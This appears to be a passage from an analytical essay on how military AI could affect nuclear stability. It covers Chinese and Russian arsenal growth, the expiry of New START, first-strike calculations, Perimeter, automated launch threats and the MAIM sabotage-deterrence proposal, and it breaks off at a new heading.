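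China and Russia have to respond before they know whether AI will let the United States find their mobile launchers, because new nuclear forces take years to build. Russia's newest missile submarines have taken an average of eight years from keel laying to delivery. China began digging its three silo fields in March 2020, and about five years later the Pentagon thought that just over 100 of the 320 silos held missiles. A government that started building only after the United States had demonstrated a way to find mobile launchers could be vulnerable for a decade.

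If half of China's 500 warheads would survive a US strike, 250 would be available for retaliation, five times the number that Chinese planners wanted. American officials could reasonably suspect that China wanted more than the ability to retaliate, and could invest in better counterforce in response. That would again reduce the share of warheads that China could expect to survive.

The formula shows how strong the pressure to build more warheads is, but a government can respond in other ways. Raising the surviving share from 10 to 50 per cent has the same effect as building 400 more warheads, and doing so with dummy launchers or better-trained crews may cost less. The formula also leaves out warheads that a state wants for other purposes, such as striking military targets in a regional war.

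### China's build-up

The main official figures come from the Pentagon's yearly report on China's armed forces.

| Year of the Pentagon's report | Chinese warheads | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | Double within a decade |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

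The Pentagon's 2025 report described slower production but kept its projection for 2030. It did not explain the slowdown, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. Schneider (2026), who thinks the Pentagon underrates the threat, asks in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* how a slowdown can be part of a "massive nuclear expansion". Independent estimates also show a slowdown. Mahmud (2026), in *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion*, cites the Stockholm institute's figure of about 20 new warheads in 2025, for a total of 620. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add 76 a year, nearly four times as many. It has added them that fast before, since the Pentagon's estimate rose by about 100 a year between the 2022 and 2024 reports.

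American forecasts of China's arsenal have been wrong in both directions. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have more than 460 by 2020. Both projections were far too high. The 2020 forecast was too low, because it expected the stockpile to double in ten years and it doubled in about two. The Pentagon's current total also has to be taken partly on trust. Kristensen and colleagues can match it only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and their search of commercial satellite images found no widespread loading of missiles there.

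A shortage of warhead material could limit the growth of China's arsenal after 2030. China has enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but would have to make more to go far beyond that. By some estimates, two new reactors in Fujian province could yield 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at a commonly assumed 4 kilograms each. China says the reactors are for civilian use.

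About 320 of China's new silos are in the northern deserts, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Another 30 are in mountains farther south and east. Attacking each of the 320 with two warheads would take 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed. The attacker would have to use that many even if most of the silos were empty, unless it could tell which ones were. China is also building more of its current submarines and developing a new class, and it probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. Early warning lets a government fire its silo-based missiles before the attacking warheads land.

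### Why is China building?

Several scholars, among them Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan, and Wu Riqiang in Beijing, explain China's nuclear buildup mainly by its fear of American counterforce and missile defence. Much of what China has built fits their view. Its desert silos are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles, and submarines and early warning both help a force to retaliate. Chinese crews also practise what the military calls survival protection. In one exercise in November 2021, officers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander had the missiles fired immediately. Kristensen and colleagues, citing Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, caution that the new silos and satellites could just as easily be meant to protect the force from a surprise attack as to support a more aggressive posture.

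The size of China's arsenal is also consistent with a buildup meant to preserve its ability to retaliate, but only on pessimistic assumptions. China has about 520 warheads, excluding the 100 or so on regional missiles. If it wants that many so that 50 would survive an American strike, its planners must expect the strike to destroy about nine in ten. Kristensen and colleagues think that no attacker could stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles while its launchers are spread among mountain tunnels. Chinese planners may be more pessimistic than that, they may want more than 50 warheads to survive, or they may have other reasons to build.

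It is harder to explain why China's rapid nuclear buildup began only around 2020. For decades China had kept a very small force, which the United States could have attacked with a far larger number of accurate missiles, and Li Bin's calculations in 2007 showed how vulnerable a force of 20 mobile launchers would be. By the time the buildup began, China had become much richer and its relations with the United States much worse, so its older fear of a US attack may have mattered more once it could afford to act on it.

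Plans for regional war, rather than the need to survive a first strike, explain part of China's build-up. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the Pentagon's assessment that China is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons for "limited nuclear counterstrikes against military targets". The Pentagon thinks the DF-26 missile would suit such a warhead. Small, accurate weapons add little to China's threat against American cities, but they would be useful if the United States fired a few nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan. About a sixth of China's current stockpile is for regional missiles, though this estimate is very uncertain.

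A third explanation is that China wants status. Chinese military texts give nuclear weapons a role in "strategic counterbalance", and Kristensen and colleagues, drawing partly on Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, infer that Beijing may expect a larger arsenal to improve its position in the world. American commanders go further, saying that China wants parity, but even 1,500 warheads in 2035 would be about two-fifths of the present American stockpile. China parades its missiles in Beijing, but Acton and Panda observe that it doesn't emphasise the expansion, and its government has barely acknowledged the silo fields. A country building mainly for status would presumably publicise the buildup more.

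The evidence on domestic politics shows how officials spent the money but gives little insight into why leaders approved it. In 2023, Xi Jinping replaced the commander and political commissar of the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, during a corruption investigation. American intelligence found in early 2024 that some silo lids did not work well enough for the missiles to launch effectively. CNN reported that sites connected with missile production and the Rocket Force had grown by 21 million square feet since early 2020, so a large industry now depends on continued orders. Corruption may help explain why production slowed, but no evidence has yet emerged that officials' or the industry's interests contributed to the decision to expand.

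According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), President Trump told Fox News on 19 November that the Chinese would stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. If he reported this accurately, the size of the American arsenal matters to Beijing, but two of the explanations could account for that. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, which would give it fewer to attack Chinese missiles with and a smaller lead in the rankings.

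Fear of a disarming strike is the best single explanation for China's silos, submarines and early-warning satellites, while the prospect of regional war better explains its low-yield weapons. Public sources don't show how many warheads China would have built without American counterforce.

### Did AI have anything to do with it?

Current AI cannot have started China's nuclear build-up. Workers broke ground on the silo fields in March 2020, so China must have made the decision earlier. China has added about 400 warheads since 2019, about 300 of them by the time of the Pentagon's 2023 report, which was published less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Its arsenal has grown most slowly in 2024 and 2025, when AI was improving fastest.

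Chinese planners had reason to worry about search technology before then, since Lieber and Press were arguing by 2018 that better sensors undercut concealment. China's choice of silos may also reflect that worry. Better recognition software does little against silos, so a state that expected its mobile launchers to become easier to find might put more missiles underground. Other motives could also explain the silos, and China's public explanations are too general to settle the matter. A defence ministry spokesman said in June 2026 that the country keeps its forces at "the minimum level required for national security" and takes no part in any arms race, but Beijing has never defined either term.

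AI is more likely to affect what China does next. The Pentagon estimates that more than 200 of China's desert silos are still empty. China could respond to an American advance in tracking by filling them. It would need missiles and warheads, but the slowest part of construction is already done.

### Russia's ways round missile defence

Russia has long been reacting to American technology. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) give several motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation, including parity with the United States, prestige, the weakness of its conventional forces, and its leaders' long-held belief that American missile defence will one day threaten their ability to retaliate. The United States left the treaty that limited such defences in 2002, and in 2018 Russia revealed a set of weapons designed to get past them.

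| Weapon | How it would get past missile defences | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | A glider that an ICBM carries up, and which then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, below the height at which American midcourse interceptors work | One regiment complete. A second reported complete in 2023, with construction still under way in March 2026 |
| Sarmat | A heavy ICBM with up to ten warheads and decoys, and enough range to approach over the South Pole | Due in 2018. Not in service by March 2026. Second known successful flight test in May 2026 |
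| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly low for intercontinental distances | Nearly a dozen failed tests. Base under construction |
| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered torpedo, which avoids missile defences altogether | Tested in October 2025. Probably not operational by March 2026 |
| Yars-M | An ICBM whose warheads each have their own engine and separate early in the flight | In development. Russia has probably tested it |

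These weapons are a response to American missile defences that barely threaten Russia's arsenal today. The 44 American interceptors might stop about 24 of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, a little over 1 per cent. Even if an American strike had already destroyed 95 per cent of the warheads, about 65 would get through. The Russian programme makes sense only as a precaution against a much larger future defence, and it has had serious setbacks. Seven people died during an attempt to recover a Burevestnik from the sea, and a failed Sarmat test in September 2024 badly damaged its launch silo.

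Russia is also responding in other ways to the search for its mobile launchers. It has deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five of its mobile missile divisions. Russia says the laser will "cover up" their movements, and Kristensen and colleagues think one of its jobs may be to blind spy satellites. In 2023 the commander of the missile forces also described a future mobile ICBM with an emphasis on stealth, though he did not mention it in his 2024 and 2025 interviews.

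Acton and Panda write that the weapons Russia unveiled in 2018 were part of the reason the United States put low-yield warheads on some submarine missiles and began developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile for its navy. The two countries had agreed to cap their long-range forces but were still competing over weapons the cap didn't cover.

Some forecasts of a Russian build-up have not come true. US Strategic Command predicted in 2020 that Russia's stockpile would grow significantly, chiefly in shorter-range weapons, but in March 2026 it put those weapons at "up to 2,000", the same figure as in 2018. The war in Ukraine has taken up much of the industry that would make new missiles, and work on silos and bombers has fallen behind schedule. Russia may therefore feel threatened but lack the industrial capacity to respond.

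### Golden Dome

China and Russia have condemned Golden Dome in two joint statements. Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that the first, in May 2025, listed it among several American policies that the two countries said raised the risk of nuclear war. The second, a year later, warned of "serious negative consequences for international security", according to the newspaper. It came days after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to build a relationship of "strategic stability".

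Governments have reasons to object to a rival's weapons whether or not they fear them, so Chinese and Russian statements alone prove little. The size of the two countries' arsenals shows no sign of a response yet. China added only about 20 warheads in the year Trump ordered Golden Dome. The estimate for Russia rose, but mostly because Kristensen and colleagues changed how they count shorter-range warheads. It is early, though, since a missile ordered in response in 2025 would take years to build.

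The formula supports Acton and Panda's view that a build-up would come before an effective defence. The space layer that the Congressional Budget Office priced could engage ten ICBMs at once. If China expected only one missile in ten to survive an American strike, it would need 100 more missiles to make up for those ten. With one warhead each, they would fit easily into the silos China has already dug. Any proposal to use AI to make interceptors cheaper should account for this build-up, because China can fill silos as soon as it expects the interceptors, before the United States has launched them.

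### The end of New START

New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. It last declared its figures in September 2022, when it had 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump told a reporter that the proposal "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but his government did not take it up.

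When New START lapsed, there were reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which Lewis and Stein discussed on their podcast in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). Asked that week about a temporary agreement, the White House press secretary answered "Not to my knowledge" (The War Zone, 2026). A State Department official then rejected Putin's offer and called New START a bad deal. Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026) quotes Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, who told a state news agency that the treaty lapsed because the United States was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". He probably meant the reserve warheads that the United States could load onto its missiles.

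The American case against extending New START rested largely on China. Gulf Today (2026) reported that some politicians argued the old limits would have kept the United States from answering China's build-up. Much of the difficulty comes from counterforce, the targeting of an opponent's nuclear forces. Aiming two warheads at each of Russia's 126 silos would take 252 warheads, and doing the same for China's 343 would take another 686. The total of 938 is about three-fifths of what New START allowed, and it doesn't include warheads for mobile launchers or submarines. If the United States gave up attacking silos, China's silo fields would give it little reason to exceed the limit.

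The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who argues that China would be unlikely to exceed the treaty's other cap, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, even if it loaded every launcher. Estimates for 2026 support this, giving China 475 ICBM launchers, 72 missile tubes on submarines and 20 bombers, or 567 in all.

Now that New START has expired, the United States and Russia could each deploy more warheads by loading them onto missiles they already have. Kristensen and colleagues say that Russia could in theory raise its deployed total by up to 60 per cent, though the 810 long-range warheads they think it has in storage would allow only about 45 per cent. Russia could arm bombers within days and submarines within months, but ICBMs might take years. The United States has nearly 2,000 warheads in storage, but the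 Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly get ahead.

So far neither the United States nor Russia has openly exceeded the old limits. Acton and Panda wrote in July that neither was known to have done so, though they expected the United States to start loading reserve warheads and Russia to follow. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two governments were not holding talks and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. At their summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks but set no limits.

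Meanwhile, the Trump administration announced a nuclear review in March. One of its main subjects is whether to build more weapons, including tactical ones for the battlefield, according to *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The article summarises a *Foreign Affairs* piece by Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks the United States should first repair its existing programmes. The new American ICBM, Sentinel, was at least 81 per cent over budget in 2024, and its first flight test has slipped by about four years. France and Britain have decided to enlarge their arsenals.

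These delays make it less likely that the United States could win an arms race by outbuilding its rivals. It could load reserve warheads fairly soon, but it would need new production lines to keep expanding its arsenal. Acton and Panda think it is badly placed for a long competition with China and Russia at once. AI might eventually speed up design, but the delays so far are mostly in factories and construction.

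### Military AI as a second response

China and Russia can also answer American AI with their own. The Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) states that by the end of 2024 China had more than 500 satellites able to watch the Earth's surface, 67 of them launched that year. Chinese developers are working on software that would let satellites in low orbit detect and track objects automatically, and on cameras that could watch one area continuously from a much higher orbit. The Pentagon also thinks China is almost certainly adding AI to the war games it uses to test its plans, including games against units that imitate the American armed forces.

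The satellites mainly threaten ships, aircraft and bases in the Pacific. They add little to the threat against American submarines and silos, though bombers on the ground are more exposed. Of the systems under development, the network of undersea sensors therefore comes closest to threatening the American second strike, but it works mainly in waters near China.

AI can also help China hide its own forces. In the formula, this raises the surviving share and so reduces the number of warheads China needs. Washington would find a Chinese investment in hiding less alarming than an equal investment in searching, but outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, because the same image-recognition program can find American ships and test whether Chinese launchers stand out.

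Public evidence on Russia is much thinner. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial, Daryl Kimball says that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to bring AI into conventional weapons and nuclear command systems, but he names no Russian programme. The projects that analysts can document are mostly autonomous vehicles, such as the Poseidon torpedo and Surrogat, a drone that imitates submarines. Russia also reportedly built a drone control centre in 2025 at Rybachy, a submarine base on the Pacific coast. None of this shows how capable the software is. Pimpale judges that Russia has little AI industry of its own, which would make a large independent effort less likely, though Russia could use Chinese models that anyone can download.

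The Chinese evidence has weaknesses too. The Pentagon's account covers developments in 2024, so it misses two years of fast progress, and it comes from the department that asks Congress for money to meet the threat. Kristensen and colleagues warn that such American assessments can lean towards the worst case. Chinese military writing often describes what the armed forces hope to do, and the faulty silo lids show that announced equipment may not work.

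These sources do not establish that China is reacting to American nuclear plans. Its fleet of surveillance satellites more than tripled between 2018 and January 2024, but China would want them for a possible war over Taiwan whatever the United States did about China's mobile launchers. American planners will still have to allow for the possibility that Chinese software could one day find American submarines, just as Chinese planners allow for American software that might find their launchers.

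## How could fear of a first strike lead to war?

New missiles take years to build, so a government that begins to fear for its nuclear forces during a crisis has to act with the weapons it already has. If its leaders think an attack is coming, they may decide to strike first, even though they would have preferred that nobody strike at all. Strategists call this pre-emption.

### When striking first looks better than waiting

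Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, analysed this choice in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). A leader who strikes first suffers whatever retaliation the rival can still manage. A leader who waits suffers a worse attack if the rival strikes, and nothing if it doesn't. Striking first therefore looks better when:

chance that the rival will attack > loss after striking first ÷ loss if the rival strikes first

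Ellsberg called the ratio on the right the "critical risk". Glaser and Fetter's calculation for an American president applies the same rule.

The table sets the loss from a full attack by the rival at 100. The last column compares the two choices when the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, so waiting has an expected loss of 10.

| Loss after striking first | Chance of attack above which striking first looks better | Advantage of waiting at a 10% chance of attack |
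|---|---|---|
| 100 | never | 90 |
| 60 | 60% | 50 |
| 20 | 20% | 10 |

If better sensors and interceptors cut the stronger side's loss from retaliation from 60 to 20, the chance of an enemy attack above which it would do better to strike first falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The advantage of waiting also shrinks, and Ellsberg thought that leaders with a lot to lose by striking would take more care to avoid accidents, false alarms and hasty decisions. If the chance of an attack rose from 10 to 30 per cent, a president facing a loss of 60 from retaliation would still do much better to wait, but one facing a loss of 20 would do better to strike.

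The rival can make the same calculation. Thomas Schelling wrote of a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side fears an attack partly because it knows the other fears one. Chinese leaders who thought the American threshold had dropped to 20 per cent would have reason to expect an attack and put their forces on alert. American intelligence would see the alert and raise its estimate of the chance of a Chinese attack, perhaps past 20 per cent. Ellsberg thought this spiral mattered most when both sides' thresholds were low.

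Ellsberg applied the model to a proposal to place American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would add a little to deterrence, but the Soviet Union could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, so they would be useful mainly to an American president who fired first. They would therefore lower the threshold for striking first on both sides. Ellsberg preferred submarines and mobile or hardened missiles, which protect the ability to retaliate without adding much to a first strike. Software for finding launchers, by contrast, improves an American first strike and does little to protect American forces.

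Missile defence can also lower the threshold for striking first, because it works best against a retaliation that the first strike has already weakened. If 30 Chinese warheads survived an American strike and today's interceptors stopped all but ten, the American threshold would fall from about 95 to 63 per cent, assuming as before that losses level off after the first few dozen warheads. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that a nationwide defence on either side would generally make a first strike more tempting.

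The model cannot predict a war, since nobody can measure these losses or probabilities in a crisis. Ellsberg described it as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". Comparisons of this kind don't always suggest danger. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) made a similar one for the American and Soviet forces of the time and found no undue instability. It warned that cutting the number of weapons could even reduce stability, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the number.

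### Pressure on the weaker side

A weaker state gains little by attacking the United States first, since American submarines would survive and retaliate. If China would lose 95 by striking first and 100 by waiting and being attacked, its leaders would have to be 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming for striking first to make sense. Better American counterforce could make being attacked worse, because after a successful disarming strike China could not retaliate and would have to accept whatever terms the United States offered. If that raised the loss from 100 to 150, its leaders would have to be only 63 per cent sure.

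A leader who fears a first strike might also choose something short of an all-out attack. During a conventional war, China might fire a few nuclear weapons, while it still could, at the bases and ships used to hunt its launchers, hoping the shock would stop the campaign. By threatening a rival's arsenal, the United States therefore risks limited nuclear use in a conventional war as much as a surprise attack on American cities.

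Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players in which some teams could attack the other side's nuclear command network and some knew that their own might be vulnerable. Fear of vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but it did encourage them to delegate or automate launch authority. The greater danger came from players' overconfidence in their own cyberattacks, which led them towards more aggressive counterforce.

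The players risked nothing, and the game was about hacking, not the search for launchers. Still, the result suggests that the simple model may overstate how readily a frightened government strikes first. It also suggests that a confident attacker may be a bigger problem than a frightened defender, and an AI system that reports a rival's forces with great certainty could create that confidence.

### Launch on warning, pre-delegation and dispersal

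A government can make its forces harder to destroy by changing how it operates them. This reduces the gain from attacking it, which in Ellsberg's model raises the attacker's threshold for striking first. But such changes usually also raise the risk of a launch that the government's leaders did not intend.

Launch on warning means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. It keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but leaves leaders very little time to decide. If confirming the attack and firing each take five minutes, leaders have 20 minutes to decide when the incoming missiles fly for half an hour, and only four when a submarine launches them from 4,000 kilometres away. A false alarm could start a war. Both superpowers accepted some of this risk. At its peak, the Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice, according to Podvig (2025),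 in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*.

Pre-delegating launch authority to commanders protects against an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off, but it also means more people could start a nuclear war. If 20 commanders could fire on their own authority, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so by mistake during a crisis, there would be about a 2 per cent chance that at least one of them did. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025).

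Dispersal, which means sending submarines to sea and launchers out of their garrisons, leaves the decision to fire with national leaders. But it takes hours, and a rival can watch it happen and may take it for preparation to attack. It also gives the rival a deadline for striking before the launchers spread out. Suppose the United States would suffer a loss of 100 if China attacked first, 20 if it struck first today, and 60 if it struck first after China's launchers had spread out. A president who put the chance of a Chinese attack at 30 per cent would expect a loss of 30 from waiting, and so would have a reason to strike today but not tomorrow.

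### How automatic was Perimeter?

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if the country's leaders were dead. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it did nothing until someone switched it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working link to the leadership, and if there was none, it gave launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that, in most accounts, it also fired rockets that broadcast the launch order to the crews.

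The American analyst Bruce Blair (1993) wrote that the Soviet Perimeter system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of contact. He believed that the Soviet Union had exercised it on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart, and that Russia still kept it on alert.

Two Soviet insiders, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, gave *Wired* a different account, which the gaming site WarfareSims quotes in *Perimeter, again*. They said Perimeter was never a doomsday machine, and that because it guaranteed retaliation, a Soviet leader who received an unclear warning did not have to respond immediately. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was to cool down "hotheads". Both men had reason to present the system as responsible. Specialists disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

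The accounts differ most on whether a person in the bunker still had to choose to launch. If someone did, Perimeter was closer to pre-delegation than to automation, and it may have made a hasty launch less likely. If Blair was right, a faulty sensor and a broken communications link could together have launched an attack that nobody had ordered. A modern government that copied the system could build either version, and other countries would find it hard to tell which one it had built.

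### Do insecure states use AI more dangerously?

Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House and worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack will largely determine how it uses AI in its nuclear forces. In his essay on AI and strategic stability, he argues that the less confident a state is, the more likely it is to use AI in ways that let a war escalate at machine speed.

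AI can allow faster reactions and longer patrols, but with some loss of reliability. A state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from extra speed and could lose a lot from an error, but one that expects to lose its leaders or launchers in the first minutes of a war may accept a higher risk of error to respond in time. Horowitz expects that pressure to automate will grow as AI speeds up conventional war, because governments may fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. He thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation tempting. Autocrats who distrust their own officers may also want to rely on fewer people to carry out a launch.

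Horowitz acknowledges that no empirical evidence yet exists to settle the matter, because armed forces have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems. His examples are suggestive at best. Senior American officials, who are confident in their submarines, have sounded unenthusiastic about using AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. But Russia has the means to retaliate, and Horowitz attributes its interest partly to conventional weakness, which is a different explanation from fear of a first strike. The case fits his argument only if leaders' beliefs matter more than the actual strength of their forces, and Russian leaders have long believed that American missile defences would one day threaten them.

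If he is right, American investment in finding launchers creates a risk whether or not the search succeeds. Chinese leaders who became less sure of their second strike could automate parts of it as well as build more warheads. The wargame's finding on delegation and automation gives this some support, though it comes from a single game.

### Would an automated threat work?

A state might also automate its nuclear launches to make its threats more believable, a motive that Schwartz and Horowitz tested. A leader's threat to start a suicidal nuclear war is hard to believe, but a computer does not take the destruction of its own side into account unless someone programs it to. Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, and a leader who handed the launch decision to a machine would be like a driver who threw the steering wheel out of the car.

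The researchers gave three British samples the same scenario. It is 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Everyone first read a vague version of the warning, then one in which Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In one form of the threat, humans kept control. In the other, Putin announced that an AI system would fire automatically, and British and American intelligence confirmed that Russia had switched it on.

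The first sample, taken in September 2023, was 800 members of the public. On average, those who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about a human decision. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent), and they rated an accidental launch over 13 points more likely. The wording may have contributed to these differences, because it stated outright that a computer would make the final decision.

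In February 2024 the researchers removed that sentence and surveyed about 1,060 other people. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In October 2024 they gave the revised version to 117 members of parliament, who each read both forms of the threat in random order.

| Average answer from MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, human decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
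|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | not given | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs were about 9 percentage points less willing to cross the line when a machine controlled the weapons, a difference of roughly ten people in a sample of this size. However, they did not find the automated threat significantly more credible or more likely to cause an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down.

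Much of the effect came from making any explicit nuclear threat. In the first public sample, 35 per cent thought a nuclear attack likely after the vague warning, and 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Explicit threats also made people more willing to spend heavily on defence and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons, so a state that made such a threat might later face a better-armed opponent.

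The experiment also left out the hardest part for a real government, which is proving that the automated system exists. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that no state would share the source code, and that a state could get the same benefit by bluffing. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and think most leaders would not automate nuclear launch. In a real crisis, an MP could also consult allies and check intelligence, which the survey did not allow. The results show that automation might strengthen a threat slightly, which could be enough to tempt a leader who was already losing a war.

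### Conventional attacks that hit nuclear forces

A state could also fear a disarming strike that nobody intended. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and about 100 of its 300 launchers probably have a nuclear role. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to destroy DF-26 launchers because they threaten its ships and bases. If it destroyed half of them without knowing which were nuclear, it would probably destroy about 50 nuclear launchers. American submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines could also mistakenly sink a submarine armed with nuclear missiles.

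Command systems have the same problem when one network carries both conventional and nuclear orders. James Acton described this danger in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), which Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), one of the wargame's designers, draws on. Chinese leaders who lost a radar or a communications hub might not know whether the United States was trying to win the battle at sea or to blind them before a nuclear attack. If they had put the chance of a disarming attack at 10 per cent, and thought such losses nine times as likely before a disarming attack as in an ordinary war, they should raise their estimate to 50 per cent.

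Software that finds targets faster would make these accidents more likely, because the United States could destroy more targets before the two governments could explain themselves. Better identification could reduce the danger if it reliably distinguished nuclear launchers from conventional ones and commanders chose to spare the nuclear ones. But the same software could also pick out nuclear launchers for a disarming strike, so Chinese leaders would have little reason to find it reassuring.

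Cyber operations add more confusion because an intruder who enters a command network to spy may look the same as one preparing to disable it. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, warns that attacks on nuclear command systems could cause confused decisions and miscalculation in a crisis. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* considers both this danger and the possibility that a government may decide not to attack a network if it knows the network also carries nuclear orders. That restraint requires the attacker to know how the rival's network fits together, and rivals keep such details secret.

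### Attacking a rival's AI projects

A state might attack even earlier, before a rival's AI had produced any weapon, in a preventive attack aimed at a future danger rather than an imminent one. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, have built a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this possibility. Under MAIM, if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by secretly spoiling the training of its models or by damaging its data centres. Expecting this, no state would try. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that governments agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

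The name recalls MAD, but the mechanism is different. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, while the new proposal depends on sabotage beforehand. A government considering sabotage faces a calculation like Ellsberg's. Sabotage looks worthwhile when:

chance that the project would bring dominance > cost of sabotage ÷ (loss from dominance × chance that sabotage prevents it)

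Suppose a state puts the loss from a rival's dominance at 100 and the harm from sabotage, including the risk of war, at 5. If sabotage is sure to work, a 5 per cent chance of dominance is enough to justify it. If sabotage would work only one time in ten, the chance has to be 50 per cent. Critics doubt both the estimate of the danger and the chance of success. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* notes that such schemes assume outsiders can detect a certain level of AI progress and interrupt it in time. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while AI development has none.

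A group led by RAND's Iskander Rehman also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that governments would come to accept sabotage as self-defence, much as they came to accept MAD. A government that had just lost a data centre to sabotage might not accept that it was self-defence, particularly if it had been using the centre for ordinary business.

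The earlier evidence weakens the case for sabotage. A lead of about seven months in AI models is too short to build the satellites and interceptors that a disarming strike would need. While a state has a secure second strike, a rival cannot simply use AI to dominate it, so it has less reason to attack the rival's data centres. But leaders act on what they believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if governments think AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from getting it, especially when the rival cannot credibly promise restraint. They recommend cooperation instead of a race. American officials who describe AI as the route to a decisive advantage strengthen Beijing's incentive to go to war, whether or not the advantage is real.

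### Would leaders give up control?

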